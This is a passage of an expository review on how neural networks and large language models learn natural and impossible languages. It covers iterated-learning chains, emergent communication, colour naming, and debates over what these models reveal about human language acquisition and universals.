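A simpler way to give a network a bias is to train it on artificial structures before training it on real language. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky used this approach in *Injecting structural hints* to compare biases in networks that then learned English, Japanese and Basque. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* applies the same approach to ideas from Chomsky's more recent theory of grammar, which builds sentences from a few basic operations. Merge combines two items into a phrase, Agree matches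 features such as singular and plural, and Move puts a phrase in a new place while leaving a trace in the old one.

The researchers generated sequences of brackets and labels that recorded the results of these operations but contained no words. They trained a transformer with a billion adjustable numbers on these sequences for 500 steps, and then on English web text. Counting those 500 steps, it needed on average 29% fewer steps to predict English as well as a network trained for 25,000 steps on English alone. Training first on random sequences gave no such reduction, and leaving out any one of the three operations made the benefit smaller.

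But the saving is not specific to this theory of grammar. Training on nested and crossing brackets, such as "([{])}", also saved 29%. A simplified version of the grammatical sequences, with a distinctive marker beside each end of a link, saved 31% and did better than sequences with the same kinds of link arranged randomly and without markers. The researchers think that such markers help the network learn to find related items, but the markers also enlarge the vocabulary, which could have its own effect. None of this made the network noticeably better at grammar. On a standard set of sentence pairs, it chose the grammatical sentence 75.5% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the network trained only on English.

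The researchers then repeated the second stage with impossible versions of English. The earlier training had no clear effect on learning shuffled text or the counting rule, but it did affect learning reversed text. The network first trained on brackets learned reversed text about as easily as ordinary English, but the one first trained on grammatical structures learned it clearly less easily.

The researchers interpret this as a human-like bias towards the direction of natural language. But in their artificial structures, verbs always come before objects and phrases always move to the left, as in English. The network may simply have learned a preference for English word order, in which case it might also do poorly on Japanese, where verbs come last, but the researchers tested it only on English. Training another network on structures with the verb last, and then testing both networks on English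 and Japanese, would show whether the bias is against impossible languages or against languages unlike English.

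## Languages passed between language models

A neural network's preference for a language can make that language more common only if the preference changes what the network passes on. Researchers can test this by putting networks in the same kind of transmission chain they use to study people. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes chains of networks that magnify a small preference for determiners like "at least four" over ones like "at least six or at most two".

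### Networks that start without a language

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Word-order biases in deep-agent emergent communication*, trained LSTMs with attention to describe routes across a grid. In one language, "left 2 right 1 up 3" meant two steps left, one right and three up. Another added a marker to each phrase to show its place in the route, as in "first left 2 second right 1 third up 3". The markers are necessary if the phrases can come in any order, but redundant if the phrases always follow the order of the route. Human languages tend to avoid such redundancy. English, for instance, has a fairly fixed word order and little case marking, while Russian has freer order and many case endings.

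The number of markers in the fixed-order language stayed constant over ten generations, even though the networks learned to speak the language faster without them. Each network had seen only phrases with markers and learned them well, so there was no variation in marking for this preference to act on.

Transmission did change the free-order language, which allowed 120 orders for routes with five parts. No network in the last generation used more than ten of them. Which orders survived depended on the random numbers the networks started from. Someone surveying these languages would find that they all had preferred orders, but not the same ones.

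The networks also came to avoid splitting a phrase around another one, which suggests a bias toward keeping related words together. However, they received each route as a sequence, and Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* that the networks may simply have been biased toward keeping the order of that sequence.

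Networks that invented their own code were even less human-like. In Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, a speaker network gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, whereas people tend to use short words for frequent things. Long messages were easier for the listener network to tell apart, and training did not penalise the speaker for length. When the researchers added a length penalty, the pattern became more human-like. *LazImpa* (2020) also obtained an efficient code, by penalising long messages and training the listener to guess the meaning as early as possible. Pressure to save effort can therefore explain why frequent words are short, but these networks had no such pressure until researchers added it.

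### Learning followed by communication

Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2023), in *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents*, tried to produce the trade-off between word order and case marking without penalising length. They copied a 2017 experiment in which Fedzechkina, Newport and Jaeger taught people one of two invented languages. In both languages, the verb came last and a marker followed two-thirds of the objects. The subject always came first in one language, while in the other the object came first half the time, so a listener who heard no marker could not tell the subject from the object.

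Each pair of recurrent networks consisted of a speaker and a listener, which first learned one of these languages from examples. At this stage, the speakers reproduced the proportions in the examples. The pairs then communicated, and training rewarded the speaker when the listener recovered the intended meaning. The speaker could now depart from the original grammar as long as the listener still understood.

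With fixed word order, 17 of the 20 pairs shortened their sentences by dropping markers, compared with 14 of the 20 people in the original experiment. With flexible order, the networks kept more of their markers, using them about 55% of the time, and object-first sentences became twice as common as subject-first ones. The listeners' accuracy on new meanings rose from 39% to about 62%. The trade-off therefore appeared even though nothing in the training favoured short sentences.

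The networks solved the problem differently from people, most of whom kept both orders and used the marker more systematically. Fourteen of the 20 network pairs shifted towards object-subject-verb order, which is very rare among real languages. Several people made the flexible language both shorter and clearer, but only one pair of networks did. Most pairs also stopped communicating successfully late in training, so the results depend on when they are measured. Lian and colleagues attribute this failure to the training method. The experiment supports the idea that communication is a cause of the trade-off, but the networks' other preferences were not very human-like.

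### Large language models as learners

Large language models can learn a small invented language from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. This in-context learning lets researchers run chains with little compute. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used it to measure the priors of GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*.

For example, to find a model's prior for a proportion, one could tell it that a coin landed heads seven times out of ten and ask for the probability of heads. If the model answers 0.6, a program simulates ten tosses of a coin with that probability and puts the result in a new prompt. The model acts as a new learner each time because each prompt contains only the latest data. If it learns like a Bayesian sampler, the distribution of its answers will eventually match its prior. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 of these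 chains of prompts in each experiment.

The method assumes that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference and that the model samples its answers. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines the second assumption. If a model always gave its single best estimate, as a maximiser does, its chains would not reproduce the prior. In-context learning also differs between models. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), o3-mini generalised invented word forms much as adults do, while GPT-4o was strongly influenced by how many different words followed a pattern. Both resembled people when learning an artificial grammar.

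Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, adapted the alien-language experiments for Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta. Each of the 27 items showed one, two or three copies of a coloured shape. The prompt gave random words for 15 of them. Two copies of the model then took turns naming an item and picking out the one the other had named. Finally, each named all 27, and the next pair learned some of those words. The researchers ran six chains of eight generations each.

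As in chains of human learners, the languages quickly became easier to learn. But the words grew longer, and the number of different words fell from 71% to 52% of the number of items. Kouwenhoven and colleagues consider both changes unlike human behaviour. They are probably right about length, since people usually shorten their words in such experiments.

It is less clear that the loss of words is unusual. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) reanalyzes the human chains of Kirby and colleagues and reports an average of 0.59 words per meaning when the researchers removed ambiguous words and 0.14 when they did not. The model's 0.52 is close to the first figure. However, the model had to communicate, which is usually enough to keep people from using one word for many things.

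Two choices by the researchers may have affected these chains. The model always produced its most probable word, so once it had repeated a word by mistake, it became more likely to repeat that word again. The researchers also passed on whichever of the two vocabularies was more systematic, which could have increased structure even if the model had no preference for it. Even so, their main measure of structure did not rise significantly over the generations.

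A follow-up, *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), compared the model directly with people in a single generation, using 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of models and 15 mixed pairs. Before communicating, people matched words to items correctly 47% of the time and the model 97%, because the answers were in its prompt. In the last round, pairs of people understood each other 80% of the time, pairs of models about 75% and mixed pairs 66%. In the final test, people used 84% as many different words as there were items, and the model 62%. The mixed pairs' words were closer to the human ones in length and variety, so the model adapted to its partner more than the partner adapted to it.

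Memory may explain some of these differences. A person has to remember the words, while the model can consult the whole list each time, so it has little trouble with long words. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) suggests that the design of such agents' memory may determine whether they can coordinate at all. Learning from a ready-made list also differs from learning a language from its use. In *GlossoGen* (2026), newcomers had to learn an existing group's language by watching its messages and what happened, and how well they learned it depended on the model.

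### Colour words without colours

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, repeated the colour experiment of Xu, Dowman and Griffiths with four large language models. The original had 20 chains of 13 people, who learned between two and six invented colour words. In the new version, a prompt paired made-up words with the red, green and blue values of colours, identified only as "features". For example, it paired "Tovo" with "Features: [0.73, 0.13, 0.20]". The model then labelled all 330 colours in a standard chart, and some of its answers became the examples in the next prompt.

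The systems started out random, but in all four models they became more similar to those of real languages and closer to the best compromise between complexity and accuracy, mostly within about four generations. Only Gemini 2.0's systems covered the whole range of complexity found in human languages. The other models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B) ended with simpler systems, perhaps because they were worse at learning from dozens of examples at once.

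Imel and Zaslavsky also rotated each final system around the colour wheel, so that the categories kept their shapes but covered different hues. If a chain had merely grouped neighbouring colours, rotation should have made little difference. For Gemini, it significantly reduced efficiency and similarity to real languages, so its categories fitted the human colour space specifically. The results for the other models were less conclusive. Gemini's systems were more efficient and more like real languages than those in the human chains.

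### Biases copied from people

Like other tests of pretrained models, these chains cannot separate a model's own biases from what it learned in training. The training text included human language and descriptions of languages and how people use them. The convergence theorem does not solve this problem, because a long chain removes the influence of its first language but not of anything that every learner had learned before the chain began.

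In *The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (2026), a pretrained model put the subject before the verb 92% of the time, as English usually does. After ten simulated generations, the figure was 99.8%. A model that had only learned the habits of English would give the same result, so the result doesn't establish a universal bias, even though most languages put subjects before verbs.

Other preferences also reflect the training text. Arzt and colleagues found that multilingual models, like monolingual ones, did better on subject-verb-object languages. The advantage disappeared only in a case like BLOOM, a multilingual model trained on very little text in most of those languages.

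Retraining a model in every generation does not remove the influence of human text if the model starts out pretrained. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the previous generation's output, starting each time from the same original model. Rare forms disappeared in a pattern that closely matched human data. The match is weak evidence of a shared learning bias, because both models had already been trained on text by people who regularise language in this way.

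Imel and Zaslavsky argue that their models were not just imitating their training data, since the words were invented and the prompts never mentioned colour. Those two features rule out copying English colour words, but a model could still identify the numbers as colours and use what it learned about colour in training, which can be detailed. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) reports, for example, that when GPT-4 was asked in Russian to name colours from their computer codes, it separated lighter from darker blues, as Russian speakers do.

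A second experiment by Imel and Zaslavsky makes this explanation more plausible. They asked Gemini to name circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini had difficulty when each circle was given as a pair of numbers, so they showed it pictures instead, and its categories then became compact and regular. They attribute the difficulty to the fact that colours often appear online as numbers, whereas such circles probably do not. If so, the colour chains depended on knowledge from training. The results with pictures suggest that Gemini also organises less familiar material, but it had trained on images too. Imel and Zaslavsky leave the origin of the bias open.

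### Keeping human text out of the chain

The surest way to avoid copying is to start with untrained networks. Zhang and colleagues did this to study the preference for keeping related words close together. They describe a 2022 study in which pretrained transformers showed this preference in English but not when producing an artificial language, as one would expect if they had copied it. Zhang and colleagues therefore taught untrained networks languages in which the verb came first or last and the subject and object could come in either order.

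In the first experiment, the networks settled on a single order regardless of length. With a simpler set of meanings, they put short phrases before long ones, which shortens the distances only when the verb comes first. They favoured short distances in both kinds of language only when training also rewarded speakers for sentences that the listener could partly understand before the end. The networks did not learn any of these preferences from human text.

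But the languages had only 32 words, and every sentence was nine words long. The successful result also came from only one simple type of recurrent network, because the researchers could not get a more complex type to communicate reliably in that experiment. Using untrained networks avoids copying, but they are much less capable than people or large language models, and their behaviour can change with small details of the task.

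Untrained networks also differ from language models in how they develop colour naming systems. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, untrained networks developed efficient, human-like systems only when they both communicated and taught new learners. Imel and Zaslavsky's language models developed such systems through transmission alone. Their training on text may have made up for the missing communication, although the two studies also used different networks and ways of learning.

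A compromise would be to train larger models from scratch on altered text and then use them in chains. One model could learn ordinary English and another a version of English with every verb before its subject. Both would then learn an invented language that mixed the two orders. If both models' chains ended with the same order, the preference for it probably would not come from the text. French- and Hebrew-speaking children similarly showed that a preference for harmony need not come from English. But smaller models struggled to form usable categories from a prompt in Imel and Zaslavsky's tests, so models small enough to train this way might need further training in every generation.

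## What language models can show about human learners

Even if an untrained network favoured the same word orders as people, we would need a further argument to conclude anything about people. Researchers have debated such arguments most openly in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints a long article together with commentaries and a reply. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argued that language models can inform linguistic theory but do not replace it. Some commentators thought this claim was far too strong.

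### Do impossible languages disqualify models?

In their commentary, Bowers and Mitchell argue that experiments with impossible languages refute language models as models of human learning. Their argument needs three premises.

1. People cannot acquire impossible languages.
2. Language models can learn at least some of them.
3. A model of human learning must be unable to learn what people cannot acquire.

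A single clear success is enough for the second premise, so it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2 learns ordinary English slightly more easily. Bowers and Mitchell add that a model's failures are uninformative. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that an algorithm that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. But the theorems don't predict which kinds, so if models and people had trouble with the same languages, that would still need an explanation.

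Results from larger models strengthen the second premise. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that the gap between natural and impossible languages narrows as models grow. In some cases, models learned reversed text, or text that obeyed a counting rule, more efficiently than natural text.

However, how well a model seems to have learned an impossible language depends on the test. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, trained GPT-2-style models on impossible versions of English. The models' ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences declined only gradually, but they produced substantially fewer good sentences at longer lengths. The drop in production matters because a person who could judge a language's sentences but not produce them would hardly count as a speaker.

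The first premise is less certain than it sounds. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Johan Bolhuis and colleagues state it in a strong form, that children are incapable of acquiring patterns based on linear order. They cite Chomsky, whose best-known example is that children learning English never move the first auxiliary to form a question. But these children hear nothing that supports the linear rule over the correct one, so their choice reveals a preference but not whether it is soft or hard. Testing whether children can acquire a linear rule would require raising them with a language that had one, which Kallini and Potts call deeply unethical. Adults are easier to test, and Futrell and Mahowald doubt that people meet the standard, since the participants in Musso's study learned impossible Italian about as well as real Italian.

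There is better evidence that children and models treat unusual languages differently. Wilcox and Newport (2026) point out in *A promise of LLMs* that children dramatically change languages that violate universals, as when the six- and seven-year-olds made a mixed word order harmonic. Language models often fail to introduce regularities that their training text lacks. According to Wilcox and Newport, adults also fail to do this, so the difference is between models and children, not between models and people in general.

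Whether the third premise is true depends on what the model is for. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi proposed that large language models are the best available theory of human language. A theory that ambitious should predict which languages people cannot learn. Futrell and Mahowald claim much less, and deny that a model has to share every human bias to be informative. In slides for a talk, Futrell (2026) compares this to vision research, where neural networks helped explain why visual systems detect edges, even though they did not capture all of visual cognition.

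If its first premise is true, the disqualifying argument therefore rules out language models as complete theories of human learning. People and models could still share a particular bias, but researchers can't assume that a model's preference is human-like until they have compared it with evidence from people.

### Is a language-specific bias necessary?

Xu and colleagues use models to ask where the human preference for harmony comes from. Their argument also has three premises.

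1. Transformers have no bias that serves only language.
2. Transformers learn harmonic languages more easily than less harmonic ones.
3. If a learner without a language-specific bias has this preference, the preference does not require such a bias.

People could therefore prefer harmony without a language-specific bias, but the result doesn't establish that they do. Xu and colleagues conclude only that it should increase our confidence in a domain-general explanation, and say that the opposite result would have reduced that confidence.

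Suppose that the domain-general and language-specific explanations start out equally likely. If the human preference is domain-general, there might be only a 60% chance that transformers share it, since they could lack the relevant bias. If it is specific to language, there might still be a 30% chance that transformers have a similar preference for some other reason. Finding the preference in transformers then raises the probability of the domain-general explanation from 50% to 67%, and not finding it lowers it to 36%. If networks could easily develop the preference in ways unrelated to people, the 30% would be closer to 60% and we would learn little from the experiment.

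Different mechanisms often achieve the same result. In his commentary, Philip Resnik gives the example of sharks, which catch prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from sharks whose brains they could examine, because they would have to rethink what catching prey requires. That is a fair defence of the sufficiency argument, which concerns only what a preference requires.

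A recent experiment shows how language models can share a human preference but differ in its details. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, tested transformers of three sizes for the human preference for keeping adjectives closest to the noun and demonstratives furthest from it. They trained the models on 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia, after splitting up noun phrases that combined demonstratives, numerals or adjectives, so that "these two dogs" became "these dogs" or "two dogs". They tested the models on 150 pairs like "two fluffy dogs" and "fluffy two dogs". The models preferred the normal order in 70% to 76% of pairs.

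The models' preference probably doesn't come from adjectives being more closely associated with particular nouns than numerals or demonstratives are, because the strength of these associations predicted the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld conclude that the preference does not require strong innate constraints, but caution that people may acquire it by a different mechanism than the models do.

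The results give some reason to think they do. The models' preference was strongest for demonstratives with numerals and weakest for demonstratives with adjectives, where people's preference is typically strongest. The text may also have contained a clue, because the filter did not count articles as modifiers and so left in phrases like "the two dogs" and "the fluffy dogs". A model that treated "these" like "the" would put it first without any knowledge of how the meanings combine. This would not explain the models' preference for "two fluffy dogs", though, which was weaker but still reliable.

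The premise that transformers have no language-specific bias is also disputed. Xu and colleagues support it by noting that the same architecture works well for images and protein sequences. In their commentary, Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz object that a network's biases are specific to its architecture, and question the distinction between domain-general and domain-specific biases. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every learner is domain-specific by this definition. In the usual sense, networks are domain-general because their biases do not limit them to learning language.

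Emmanuel Chemla and Ryan Nefdt raise a harder problem in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*: before anyone trains a model, engineers have selected its design from many alternatives, in a process that resembles natural selection. Engineers developed the transformer largely for tasks involving text, so they may have unknowingly favoured biases that suit language. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, LSTMs showed almost no sign of GPT-2's preference for natural text, which makes this more plausible, although the training was very short. A human-like preference would be better evidence for a domain-general explanation if it also appeared in networks designed for other kinds of data.

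### Models as stand-ins for another theory

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model is not itself a theory of human language. People can tell whether a sentence is correct as well as whether it is likely, but language models provide only probabilities. For example, people know that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is wrong, even though this kind of mistake is common.

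But a model could still stand in for a theory that makes this distinction and posits few built-in linguistic biases. It is very hard to work out what such a theory predicts a child would learn from the speech they hear, so researchers can instead train a model on a similar amount of text. If the model acquires a rule, perhaps a child with few linguistic biases would too. If the model fails, that favours a theory with richer biases. The argument assumes that the model, like the child the theory describes, has few linguistic biases, and that this similarity determines whether they learn the rule.

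Ziv and colleagues tested eight models on three features of English questions. One appears in "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" Here "which boy" is the object of both "hated" and "loved", so "loved" cannot take another object, such as "Ann". A model passed if it gave "yesterday" a higher probability than "Ann" after "loved", by any margin. Another feature is a rule against questions like "Who did you say that loves Sue?", which is fine without "that". Children hear little evidence for this rule. In 11,308 utterances addressed to children, researchers found no questions of the excluded kind and only 13 of the corresponding kind without "that".

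The models' training text ranged from the equivalent of ten months of a child's experience to more than 800,000 years. All but one preferred the ungrammatical version in the great majority of pairs. The exception was a LLaMA model from Meta, which was trained on by far the most text.

These failures are weak evidence for innate linguistic biases. A small model might fail because it learns inefficiently in general, a weakness that the theory need not assume. The test also compares two different words, "Ann" and "yesterday". Verbs like "loved" usually have an object right after them, so a model that has partly learned the rule may still give "Ann" a higher probability. Futrell and Mahowald describe how to control for such effects in tests of verb agreement by varying the context as well as the word. Here, researchers could measure whether putting "which boy" at the start of the sentence makes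 "Ann" less likely.

Ziv and colleagues also compared four real languages with altered versions. Partial reversal made the languages harder for a transformer to learn, but other alterations often did not. They found much the same in a later study of nine languages. They call inferences from ease of learning to universals "particularly weak" in both directions. A pattern that is slightly easier to learn may still not become common, and one that is no easier to learn may be common because it helps people communicate. They think such learners belong in models of cultural evolution, where small advantages can grow over generations.

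In both the sufficiency and the proxy arguments, a success is more informative than a failure, because a single network that acquires a rule proves that a learner of that kind can do so. A network might fail only because it needed different text or settings. The proxy argument also leaves unclear what models stand for. Ziv and colleagues attribute the view only tentatively to other researchers, and complain that nobody has specified the theory that models are supposed to represent. Futrell rejects the idea that models are proxies and describes them as "comparative systems" that share some properties with people but not others.

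### Using models to find human biases

Kallini and Potts propose a four-phase cycle for learning from the whole pattern of a model's successes and failures, instead of using impossible languages as a pass-or-fail test.

1. Find examples of possible and impossible languages.
2. Train models on closely matched pairs of them.
3. Study the models' biases and state linking hypotheses, which connect features of the model to features of human cognition.
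4. Look for designs, training texts and training tasks that separate possible from impossible languages better, then return to phase 2.

Many current models effectively have perfect memory over long sequences of words. Kallini and Potts suggest that reducing this capacity might strengthen the models' preference for keeping related words close together. The linking hypothesis would be that the reduced capacity corresponds to limited human memory. Kuribayashi and colleagues have already tested networks with restricted memory, and most of them matched real word-order frequencies better under the restriction.

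Futrell and Mahowald suggest that people and models may share another bias, against rules whose result depends on every detail of the input. For example, a language could accept a word only if it contained an odd number of "s" sounds, so that adding or removing a single "s" would always change whether the word was acceptable. A transformer can represent such a rule, but almost any small change to the network's weights would destroy it, so training is unlikely to find it. Linguists know of no language with a rule like this, although it would be easy to state. People do have to count in a similar way to understand "They are not not not wearing a tie", but such sentences are rare and confusing.

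Soft biases like these might combine to produce strong universals. Wilcox and Newport compare this to the way ducklings become attached to their mothers. Ducklings follow moving objects as soon as they can walk, respond more strongly to some shapes than others, and later begin to run away from unfamiliar things. Under normal conditions, these tendencies reliably lead ducklings to attach to a duck, although no single tendency specifies that outcome.

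Kallini and Potts judge a model's usefulness by the power of its linking hypotheses, but do not say what would count as failure. One bad sign would be a redesigned model that separated the languages in phase 1 but not new ones. Such a model would be little more than a classifier for a list linguists drew up, and would repeat any mistakes in that list. Another bad sign would be very different designs that all separated the languages equally well, because nobody could tell which of their biases people share. The programme would fail most clearly if its linking hypotheses never correctly predicted anything new about people.

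Hunter's proposed comparison of a counting rule with a phrase rule could provide such a test. Both rules can separate a marker from its verb, so a preference for locality gives a learner no general reason to favour the phrase rule. If people learned the phrase rule much more easily at comparable distances, locality could not fully explain the difference. Researchers would have to look for another bias and check whether a model with that bias also learned the phrase rule more easily.

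### Text, conversation and the measure of learning

Models and children learn from very different evidence. Even small models trained on 100 million words may be trained on more words than a child hears. Ziv and colleagues equate that amount with nine years of experience, assuming about 30,000 words a day. At the 2 to 7 million words a year that Dupre cites, a child would need between 14 and 50 years to hear as many. Wilcox and Newport note that models trained on this amount of text still do worse than people.

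Children and language models differ in how many words they receive, but the difference in how varied their data are may matter more. Lampinen argues in *Rich data drive generalization* that varied data can change how a learner generalises, even if the variation is unrelated to the generalisation. Children hear language while they see, touch and do things, so a model that reads the same number of words has less varied evidence. A small model may therefore fail for lack of rich data rather than lack of an innate bias, which is a problem for the proxy argument. The sufficiency argument has a different problem, because a preference that appears only after billions of words is little evidence about what children could learn without a language-specific bias.

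Most of the models in these experiments also learned without talking to anyone. In their commentary, Jennifer Culbertson and colleagues argue that communication stops languages from becoming highly predictable but useless. A model that only predicts text isn't under this pressure, so it may fail to develop a human preference because it never converses. Futrell and Mahowald accept this criticism of ordinary text prediction and expect AI agents, which pursue goals and interact with others, to make better subjects. But a model trained with feedback from people could also acquire their linguistic preferences that way.

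The choice of measure can change the conclusion even within one experiment. Altered English was harder for Xu and colleagues' models to predict over training as a whole, but mostly not by the end. The final scores could therefore support the view that models can learn anything, while the learning curves could support the view that they share human preferences. Kallini and Potts point out that language models have no inherent threshold for having learned a language, and they suspect that human learning is also a matter of degree.

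To explain a universal, researchers need to know what learners pass on, and neither learning speed nor final perplexity measures this directly. Janarthan and colleagues' models kept much of their sensitivity to grammar but had trouble producing long sentences, so anyone learning from their output would receive a distorted version of the language. Janarthan and colleagues suggest that such failures could link models' behaviour to the absence of impossible languages. Researchers could test this by training new models on the original models' output for several generations, with no more text in each generation than a child hears.
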